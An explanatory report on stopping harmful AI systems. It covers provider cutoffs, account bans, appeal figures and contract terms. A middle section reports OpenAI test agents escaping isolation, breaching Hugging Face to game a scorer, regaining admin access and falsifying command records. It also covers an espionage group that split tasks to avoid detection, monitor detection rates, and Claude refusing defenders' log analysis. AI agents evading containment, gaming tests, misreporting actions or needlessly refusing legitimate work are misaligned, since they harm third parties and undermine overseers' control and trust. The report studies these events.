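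Some of this advice is older than today's agents. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 asked the company's developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version of a system or turn off a feature, and how long each would take to reach every user. Perez found similar advice on returning to an earlier version in ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) applied the idea to agents, proposing that users should always be able to start a graceful shutdown and that agents should prepare a fallback in advance. For example, if an agent stopped after inviting two of the five people needed for a meeting, the fallback would tell those two that the meeting might not happen.

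O'Brien and colleagues wanted the provider to take a larger role by defining fallback options for its customers before an incident, helping put them in place during a cutoff, and stating in its contracts that it may restrict the model. A customer such as an emergency service could then arrange a substitute before it needed one.

Later company policies add little to this advice. Perez examined Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI's frameworks for handling dangerous models. They include commitments to delay or withhold a model, but he found no provision for halting one already running. OpenAI's current monitor for developers works much like an instant cutoff, since it leaves the developer to end the work. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would have the government consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system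 or an earlier version.

Perez would go further and require some of this preparation by law. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service running during an interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. Institutions would keep copies of essential records where no agent could reach them, and test restoring them. The law would also require a delay before certain actions became permanent. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a deleted file would stay recoverable for a time. In the migration, such a delay would save the 3,800 records even if everyone had forgotten the job at 2 a.m. Delays also slow legitimate work, so Perez would limit them to actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

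## What provider cutoffs have stopped and what they have missed

A provider can cut off only the misuse it notices. Providers have closed the accounts of spies, fraudsters and propagandists, but most of what outsiders know about those bans comes from the companies' own reports. In a better-documented failure in July 2026, OpenAI had the technical means to stop a group of its own agents but did not realise in time that it needed to.

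### Accounts closed for misuse

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code for espionage. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude needed Anthropic's servers for all of this, so the company had thousands of opportunities to refuse.

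Individual requests raised little suspicion because the operators had divided the attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, and had told the model they worked for security firms testing defences. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them, but this kind of detection tends to come late because a suspicious pattern has to build up before anyone can see it. Anthropic has since started work on systems that would detect such attacks earlier.

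Anthropic does not say when the operation began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran before detection. In the ten days after detection, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans ended the group's use of those accounts, but Claude had already extracted passwords and internal data from some victims, and the group had apparently passed its access to other teams. Those teams could use that access without Claude, and only the victims could shut them out. For organisations that the group had already entered, Anthropic's warning probably helped more than the bans.

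Anthropic does not report whether the group returned. It can see only how people use Claude, so it could not have seen the group's work directly if they had switched to another company's model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and *illicit distillation*, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. Paganini's *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (2026) highlights the case in its title. Constantin's *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (2026) highlights spying, weapons software and distillation cases with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

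These cases show that Anthropic finds and acts on several kinds of serious misuse, but not what share of such misuse it finds. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, and a company cannot report an operation it never noticed. An operation described as "disrupted" may also continue elsewhere after the group loses its accounts.

### The attack that OpenAI did not recognise as its own

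In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full abilities and ran the agents in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

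Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

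OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
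| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared software service, which had crashed | Took the service offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 9–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not know about the attack |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | Began stopping the tests and investigating |
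| July 20 | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

OpenAI ran the models, the agent programs and the servers, so it was in the strongest position any provider can have to stop the agents. On June 27 its staff traced the alert to the right test, but they had no rule requiring them to stop it. On July 5 they did more, but treated the problem mainly as a security flaw in one service. They fixed the flaw and restarted the tests, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

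Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing who was attacking. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first detected the intrusion with its own AI tools for sifting through security alerts. The company closed the hole, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It later published a timeline. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, the last of them on July 13, after its security team had cut off network access.

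The defenders may have been lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of July 12, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. The agents had also found little that helped them trick the scorer. Activity against Hugging Face had therefore fallen sharply before the final stop.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. It linked the breach to the agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure and a week after the break-in ended. OpenAI found stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already replaced because of the theft, among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

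The July 19 alert that led to this discovery came from agents attacking OpenAI's own network. In one test that day, agents running a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access, which showed that the system was still unsafe after the first agents' runs had ended. Within hours, OpenAI had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, but the full clean-up was slow. Staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work using that family of models, then found another version still in use on July 29 and shut it down too.

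Most of the evidence about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside researchers to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues confirm that OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope, and they did not check the claims in the company's report. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot show why nobody stopped them in June.

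Like OpenAI, Anthropic discovered such a problem late. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of legislation, recounts that Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests after OpenAI's discovery. Anthropic found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, after a vendor had wrongly given the models internet access.

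### OpenAI's new rule for pausing

After the incident, OpenAI made pausing the default response to its most severe alerts about agents. A monitor reads an agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

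Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, which they did not need in June. The rule would probably have led to a pause after the June 27 alert if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

The procedure could still take an hour, with 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the decision. The actions that Hugging Face recovered average about 160 an hour, and the pace was faster at the height of the attack. Agents could do a lot of damage in that hour, though far less than in the three weeks between the June alert and the July shutdown. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. Its stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would remove the delay, but also the chance for a person to spot a false alarm first.

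OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and no such monitor was running on those tests. But OpenAI ran this check after the breach, and during its investigation it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an incident that looks different.

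A monitor also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. These falsifications were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors read. Still, an agent that can falsify a record to pass a test might do the same to avoid a shutdown.

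Published detection rates are modest. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring for sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, caught only eight of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and never caught 20 of them.

OpenAI designed the 30-minute rule for its own training and test runs, so it loses time and computing power when staff pause one by mistake. If a provider applied the same rule to customers' agents, the customers would bear the losses from false alarms.

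### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Single cases cannot show how often harmful AI systems keep running. Perez looked for a pattern in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 version to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each separately coded the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

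Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, about 80 percent. Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a product after the damage was complete did not count. The other 241 incidents ended in several ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
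| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

The 34 cutoffs by platforms and cloud providers most closely match remote shutdown by a provider, and they make up less than 3 percent of the incidents. The true share of provider cutoffs may be higher, because the 76 private decisions include cases where companies withdrew their own AI systems.

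Perez also asked why nobody had stopped the other 972 systems. He found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 cases, someone had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In 506, nobody had the legal or institutional authority. For example, American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict reoffending, and no institution was set up to suspend it, although its errors and racial bias were well documented. In the other 126 cases, the technology for a stop did not yet exist. When a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016, it had no system that could recognise the hazard in time.

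The balance was reversed among agentic systems that nobody could stop, where the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in only five. Of the 30 technical cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, six involved software agents and one involved another kind of system. The total is weak evidence that providers need better switches more than clearer rules, because a car's failure to detect a lorry is very different from a provider's failure to notice a suspicious account. Six cases are too few to show what usually goes wrong with software agents.

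The coding has weaknesses too. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.46 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules that he fixed before applying them to the whole set, and he decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, which suggests that the models sometimes made the same mistake.

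One coding rule had a large effect on the legal figure. Perez classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a remedy that worked across borders. He acknowledges that screening such content reliably is also technically infeasible, so another researcher could classify many of these cases as technical.

The database contains only what people reported, and they report public harms such as deepfakes more than less visible failures. A ban that prevented a fraud would probably never appear in it. Threat reports have the opposite bias because they cover cases the provider caught. The 80 percent figure is therefore good evidence that many harmful systems run without interruption, but it does not measure how often provider cutoffs fail.

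### Where banned users can go

Even a quick ban may only move the harm elsewhere. A banned user can open a new account, switch to another provider or run an open-weight model. If all three are easy, the ban delays the harm only until the user has done one of them.

The espionage group was well prepared to move to another model. The program that directed its attack was separate from Claude and relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. It also recorded in ordinary files the systems it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack. According to Anthropic, these files let the group resume work after an interruption and hand it to other operators. A careful business would prepare for a cutoff in much the same way, by saving checkpoints and using a program that can work with more than one model.

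The group might still have had trouble with a new provider, because Anthropic shared information about the attack with industry partners, so other companies had a chance to recognise the pattern. But nobody can ban the user of an open-weight model running on private machines. Such models have been weaker than the best hosted ones, but OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. During the attack, Hugging Face could not tell whether the intruder was using a hosted or an open-weight model.

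A ban also does little once the user has what they came for. Someone who has copied enough of a model's answers to train a rival no longer needs the account, and neither does a thief who has a working password. A ban does more against a fraudster whose agent has to answer victims all day, because the fraudster loses business as soon as the model stops.

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Suppose a group breaks into two organisations a week with a hosted agent, and a ban delays it by one week. If the group has a fixed list of targets, it will reach them all a week later, and the ban will have prevented nothing unless the targets improve their defences in that time. If the group's replacement model is only half as productive, the ban will also prevent one break-in a week for as long as the group has to rely on that model.

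A weaker replacement can therefore hinder a user more than the delay in switching. Claude did most of the espionage group's hands-on work, so a weaker model would have required more human labour or produced fewer break-ins. Even Claude invented credentials that did not work, so people had to check its results. A well-funded state group can make up for a weaker model more easily than a small-time criminal can. But almost all the cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models; the exception was a distillation case involving its more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models. Many of these users had evidently managed without Anthropic's strongest models, which should make a replacement easier to find.

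A provider's records can also help victims whom a ban comes too late to protect. Anthropic used its logs to reconstruct the espionage campaign and identify victims, some of whom may not have known that anyone had broken in. A quick ban can make this evidence harder to gather, because an attacker who loses one account knows to change methods or hide the others, but waiting gives the attacker more time to operate. Anthropic banned each account as it found it and kept investigating.

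## How legitimate users come to be suspended

Providers' threat reports describe only a small share of the bans they issue. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. A company can't investigate that many accounts one by one, so software makes most of the first judgments, and some of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly describe parts of the process, but neither publishes how often it bans someone by mistake.

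### From the first signal to the ban

A freelance programmer might use a coding agent to test the security of her clients' software. She might connect through a *VPN*, a service that routes her traffic through another server, often in another country, and pay with a company card that two colleagues also use for their own accounts. All of this is legitimate, but any of it can make her account look suspicious.

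The first sign of a violation may be what a user asks the model to do. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers are versions of Claude. Each looks for one kind of violation, and several can run at once during a conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists classifiers, along with blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files. A hash match is strong evidence, but a request to find a flaw in a login page is much weaker evidence because a security tester and an intruder could send the same words.

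The programmer's location is another signal. Anthropic names three grounds for a ban in its help centre: repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location. If the programmer uses a VPN server in an unsupported country, she can appear to be there. People in unsupported countries also use VPNs to appear to be in supported ones, so a provider has some reason to distrust VPN connections.

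An identity check can lead to a disputed ban even when it confirms who the user is. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reported complaints from people whom Anthropic had blocked after they verified themselves with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). If so, the subscriber's location would not explain the ban, but Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Users inside Russia had begun reporting bans on October 1. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) describes letters from Anthropic that cited suspicious signals of a rule violation. Those bans may have enforced the company's rules on supported regions.

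Payment details and devices can also connect one account to another. Around November 2, 2026, OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or a payment card. The limit obstructs resellers who open subscriptions in bulk, but it could also affect three colleagues who share a card. Providers also want to find a banned fraudster's other accounts, and a shared card is an obvious clue. If OpenAI banned one of the programmer's colleagues, their shared card could link the programmer to that ban.

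OpenAI gave its fullest account of how it handles violations in its EU transparency report for 2024. An automated system tracked each account's violations and sent warnings, and users who repeatedly misused a service could lose access to it or to their whole account. OpenAI wrote that the violations behind a termination were "typically a result of manual review by human agents". In its May 2026 policy, OpenAI says only that staff "may" review flagged content. The two documents have different purposes, so the change in wording doesn't prove that the practice changed.

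Anthropic also sends warnings. When a business calls Anthropic's models from its own programs, the warnings depend on how much violating activity Anthropic sees across the whole account, so a few abusive customers can put the business's entire service at risk. Anthropic's transparency reports don't state whether a person confirms a ban before it takes effect.

Both companies therefore disclose the kinds of signals they use, the possible penalties and how to appeal. They withhold the thresholds, the weight they give each signal and the share of bans that a person checks first. OpenAI's 2024 report has a section on accuracy and error rates, but its figures come from an internal test in which a new model for moderating text and images did 42 percent better than the old one. The test did not measure how many account terminations were wrong.

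### The appeal

The programmer may learn of the ban from an email or only when she tries to log in. To appeal to Anthropic, she would log in with the banned account and fill in a form, which goes to its Safeguards team. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than normal. OpenAI directs users to a link in the ban email or a form in its help centre. Google allows no more than two appeals in some disabled-account cases, according to *Public Data*, a comparison of company disclosures by the campaign No AI Lockout.

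In its 2024 report, OpenAI stated that a human agent reviewed appeals against terminations, but some users now doubt this. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) quotes a subscriber of about four years who appealed in November 2026. OpenAI refused the first appeal within minutes and a second, more detailed one in about a minute. Later messages to support got instant replies referring to the closed appeal, and the user called this "a closed loop with no recourse". A one-minute refusal suggests that software made the decision, though the only evidence for the timing is the user's own post.

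### Why an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce more false alarms than correct ones if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are malicious. A detector that catches 95 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the legitimate ones would flag 9,500 malicious accounts and 49,950 legitimate ones. Only about 16 percent of the flagged accounts would be malicious.

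The general formula is:

share of flagged accounts that are malicious = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the share of accounts that are malicious, *d* is the share of malicious accounts that the detector flags, and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate accounts that it flags.

| False-alarm rate | Malicious accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are malicious |
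|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9,500 | 49,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 999 | 90% |

Catching more abusers hardly makes the alarms more reliable. If the detector caught every abuser and kept its false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only to 17 percent. The proportion of malicious accounts in the group being checked matters much more. In a group where 1 account in 100 is malicious, about 66 percent of the original detector's alarms would be correct. A provider can therefore trust an alarm about a batch of new accounts that share one payment card more than the same alarm about a four-year subscriber.

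Human review can correct many of the mistakes. If reviewers checked all 59,450 flagged accounts, cleared 90 percent of the legitimate ones and confirmed 95 percent of the malicious ones, the provider would ban about 14,000 accounts, of which about 5,000 would be legitimate. At five minutes an account, the review would take roughly 5,000 hours. Reviewers would also need evidence that the software did not use, since a reviewer who sees only the request that triggered the alarm may misread it in the same way.

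The more often a provider checks an account, the more likely it is to flag a legitimate user by mistake. If a provider tested each account once a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, and each day's result were independent, about 3.6 percent of legitimate users would set off at least one false alarm in a year. In practice the alarms would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as security testers, whose ordinary work resembles an attack. The false-alarm rate can therefore be high for a particular profession even when the average is very low.

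All these inputs are invented because providers don't publish the real figures. An outsider estimating how often bans are wrong has to start from the number of appeals.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The figures below come from its February 2025 report and the updates of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The *overturn rate* is the share of appeals that end with the decision reversed.

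| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

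The share of Anthropic's bans in early 2026 that were mistakes could differ from 10.6 percent, because only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal and the people who appeal are not typical. Someone who registers a thousand accounts with a script has little reason to contest each ban, and such accounts probably make up a large part of the 11.4 million. A legitimate user has more reason to appeal, but may not know how, or may find it easier to open an account with another company.

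The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.37 percent of the bans. If Anthropic reversed only mistaken bans, this is roughly the minimum share that were mistaken. If accounts that never appealed were wrongly banned as often as those that appealed, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes, but that figure is almost certainly too high because of the bulk registrations. The true share could exceed the overturn rate, since Anthropic may have wrongly refused some appeals. Some appeals may have been awaiting an answer when Anthropic counted, and others may concern bans from an earlier period.

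The rise in the overturn rate from 3.3 to 10.6 percent is hard to interpret. Bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become better at correcting them. The mix of bans may also have changed. Anthropic's 2025 reports described bans for violations of its usage policy, but by January 2026 its description also covered breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. A user wrongly banned for being in an unsupported country can disprove the claim with a document, while a user suspected of hacking has to prove what they intended. A larger share of location bans could therefore raise the overturn rate even if Anthropic judged each type of case as well as before. Anthropic does not publish a breakdown by reason that would show which explanation is correct.

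OpenAI publishes no comparable worldwide figures on bans or appeals. The headline figures in its *Trust & transparency* for the first half of 2026 cover only government requests for data and 126,597 reports to a US child-protection centre. OpenAI reports its EU enforcement in separate spreadsheets, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service and that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions. Those numbers therefore can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's. No AI Lockout found no such table for Google's AI services either. According to the European Commission, online platforms in the EU reversed 30 percent of the moderation decisions that users appealed internally, but most of these platforms judge posts, not the use of an AI model.

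### Disputed suspensions in 2026

Google has made the clearest public admission of a mistaken suspension. On November 28, 2026, a developer named Noah posted that Google had disabled his account. The ban came while he was trying to complete an identity check required to use the models in Antigravity, Google's coding agent. Millions of people saw the post, and Google restored the account within a day. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts. Google also said that the ban had nothing to do with his use of AI, and that it normally responds to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity by warning the user and then disabling only that service.

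On October 23, OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "cyber abuse". Two days earlier, the researcher, who goes by log4j, had published work on *reverse engineering* a Samsung television, which means taking it apart to learn how it works. Log4j said they owned the television. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The apology email, which the researcher published, didn't mention reverse engineering or explain the error.

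Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, found other users whom OpenAI had warned or restricted after they asked Codex to examine hardware or even their own code. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering, and that a fix was coming. This is good evidence that log4j's ban was part of a wider error, though nobody has published how many people were affected.

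The same boundary can obstruct people defending against an attack. 新智元 reports that when Hugging Face analysed the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, Claude models refused many of its requests because they treated the attack logs as an attack. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines. A refusal is milder than a ban, but both occur because software can't determine the purpose of the material.

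The evidence about OpenAI's suspensions in June 2026 is thinner. At the end of that month, ChatGPT Pro subscribers complained on OpenAI's forum that they had lost their accounts. A week later, one of them reported that OpenAI had restored their account and apologised for a wrongful ban, but had moved them from the paid plan to the free one. VPNLab.io takes this from a Russian news site, so it is second-hand evidence of one admitted error and doesn't show that the other bans were mistakes.

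A larger wave of complaints began on November 7. Users, some of whom paid $200 a month, said they logged in to find that OpenAI had deleted or deactivated their accounts, and most said they had received no email first. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) labels these reports unverified. One user belonged to an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity specialists and protected the login with a physical security key. Another said they had only one account, which OpenAI closed over a link to a banned account, and that OpenAI refused their appeal about an hour later.

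Many of the November bans may have been correct. *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, found the complaints concentrated among accounts that were registered in bulk, bought in low-price regions, shared, or used to resell access. It also described the bans as an automated batch process with no individual review, but that description came from users, not OpenAI. The company's support account replied that it couldn't discuss individual accounts on a public forum, and gave no reason for the bans. Without a reason or a total number of bans, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the banned users were legitimate.

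Bans on whole companies are the hardest to check. 第一财经 mentions that Anthropic overnight cut off a business with three million users and, in another case, banned more than 60 paying accounts at once, but it names neither customer and gives no outcome. Anthropic does confirm that such suspensions happen. According to its help centre, users whose own accounts are in good standing, but whose organisation Anthropic has put "on hold" because of unusual activity, can press a button to request a review.

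Known corrections provide little evidence of how an ordinary appeal goes. Noah had an audience of millions, and a Google DeepMind employee promised a worried developer that the problem would be fixed. OpenAI reversed its decision in the log4j case after well-known programmers criticized it publicly. Users without such attention can only submit the appeal form, and most never report how their cases ended.

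### What a suspended user loses

The programmer can often buy access to another company's model the same day she is suspended, but her saved work is harder to replace. People caught in the November wave described losing years of conversations, notes and diaries. How much a wrongly banned user loses could depend on whether the provider still lets them export their data. OpenAI lets users export their data, but not while logged out, and according to VPNLab.io the company does not make clear whether a separate request through its privacy portal works for a deactivated account. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete the account, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation.

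Suspended users can also lose access to money in their accounts. The ban on log4j's account locked up about $500 in credit until OpenAI restored access. Whether a provider has to refund such a balance depends on the contract.

A ban can stop an agent in the middle of a job, which is a risk that conversations do not carry. If the provider hosts the agent, the customer may also lose access to the files and logs needed to repair the damage and write a convincing appeal. A hobbyist can tolerate an eleven-day suspension, but a business whose agent answers customers or pays suppliers would have to replace the agent long before then.

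A suspension does more damage when one login opens many services. Sharma points out that a person who loses a whole Google account can lose email, photos, files and the means to reset passwords elsewhere. Another developer, Ed Andersen, reported that Google froze his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income, which led to his suspension from YouTube's programme for paying creators. Andersen didn't report losing his email or attribute the freeze to AI, but his case still led developers to consider keeping Gemini away from their main accounts, because they feared that an error in one service could disable the others. Google's assurance that misuse of Gemini affects only Gemini addresses part of that fear, but it doesn't cover a false alarm from the security system that disabled Noah's whole account.

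### Why providers explain so little

A provider has a real security reason to withhold details. If it told a fraudster that a shared payment card had exposed 40 accounts, the fraudster would use 40 cards next time. Privacy is another reason, because explaining that one account was closed over its link to another might reveal something about the other owner. OpenAI cited a similar privacy concern when it refused to discuss the November bans publicly on its forum, although that would not prevent it from giving each user a reason in private.

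If a person spent five minutes on each of the 11.4 million bans that Anthropic imposed in six months, the work would take 950,000 hours, or about 950 full-time staff. Reviewing 398,000 appeals at ten minutes each would take about 66 staff. Staffing is therefore a strong argument against having a person investigate before every ban, but only a weak argument against having a person read every appeal.

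These reasons justify keeping the detection method secret more than the accusation. The notice to log4j revealed no threshold or technique, but the words "cyber abuse" gave the researcher enough information to reply that the work involved only the researcher's own devices. A November user who saw only that the account no longer existed had no accusation to answer. Under OpenAI's policy, the company "may" notify users with details and reasons, but it doesn't have to. A malicious user already learns from the ban that the provider has noticed something, so naming the general category gives away little more, and it may be the only way for an innocent user to know which facts would help.

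## What the terms of service allow

A provider that suspends a customer by mistake may not have broken its contract. Providers write the terms, and most terms let them suspend a customer on suspicion, without warning, and limit what they owe if the suspicion proves wrong. Clauses on competition, regions and resale can also justify a cutoff even when the customer's agent is harmless.

### Consumer and business contracts

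The customer's plan determines which contract applies. According to Anthropic, its consumer terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, while its commercial terms cover the API and the Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Code is available under both. The freelance programmer in the earlier example would be under the consumer terms if she used Claude Code on a Pro plan and under the commercial terms if she used it with an API key, even if her work was the same.

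Consumer law limits what a company can impose on private individuals. Business contracts leave more to the parties. A small business that clicks "I agree" cannot negotiate, but a large customer may be able to. In OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025, for example, the order form that a customer signs overrides the standard terms.

The table compares five sets of standard terms. "Europe" here means the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK.

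| | Anthropic consumer, outside Europe | Anthropic consumer, EEA and Switzerland | Anthropic business | OpenAI consumer, outside Europe | OpenAI business, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an immediate cutoff | Suspected breach, legal need, or a general right to end access | Suspected material breach, legal need, urgent security reasons | Suspected breach, risk to the service, illegality, materially higher costs, or a supplier's cutoff | Breach, legal need, possible harm to anyone | Breach, legal need, "security emergency" |
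| Notice | None required | None on these grounds, otherwise 30 days | Reasonable efforts for a suspension, 30 days for most terminations | None promised | Reasonable efforts to warn first, unless urgent |
| Time to correct a breach | None | None | 30 days before termination, none before suspension | None | 30 days before termination, none before suspension |
| Reasons owed | None | None | Details of the breach, for termination only | None | Notice of the breach, for termination only |
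| Refund | None after a breach, otherwise the unused part | None after a breach, otherwise the unused part | Not covered, except by separate terms for credits | Only if the law requires it | Only if the law or the agreement requires it |
| Data after termination | Anthropic may delete it | Anthropic may delete it | No right to retrieve it in the main terms | No right to retrieve it | OpenAI normally deletes it within 30 days |
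| Limit on liability | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Six months' payments or €100, whichever is more, with exceptions | 12 months' fees, and nothing for a permitted suspension | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' payments, with exceptions |
| Disputes | San Francisco courts | Irish or local courts | Arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin | Arbitration or small claims court | Arbitration or small claims court |

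Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service* were still in effect on October 21, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on January 1, 2026. That day, OpenAI also replaced the business agreement shown in the table (ConductAtlas, 2026). The new agreement keeps the non-refundable fees, the 12-month limit and compulsory arbitration, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas.

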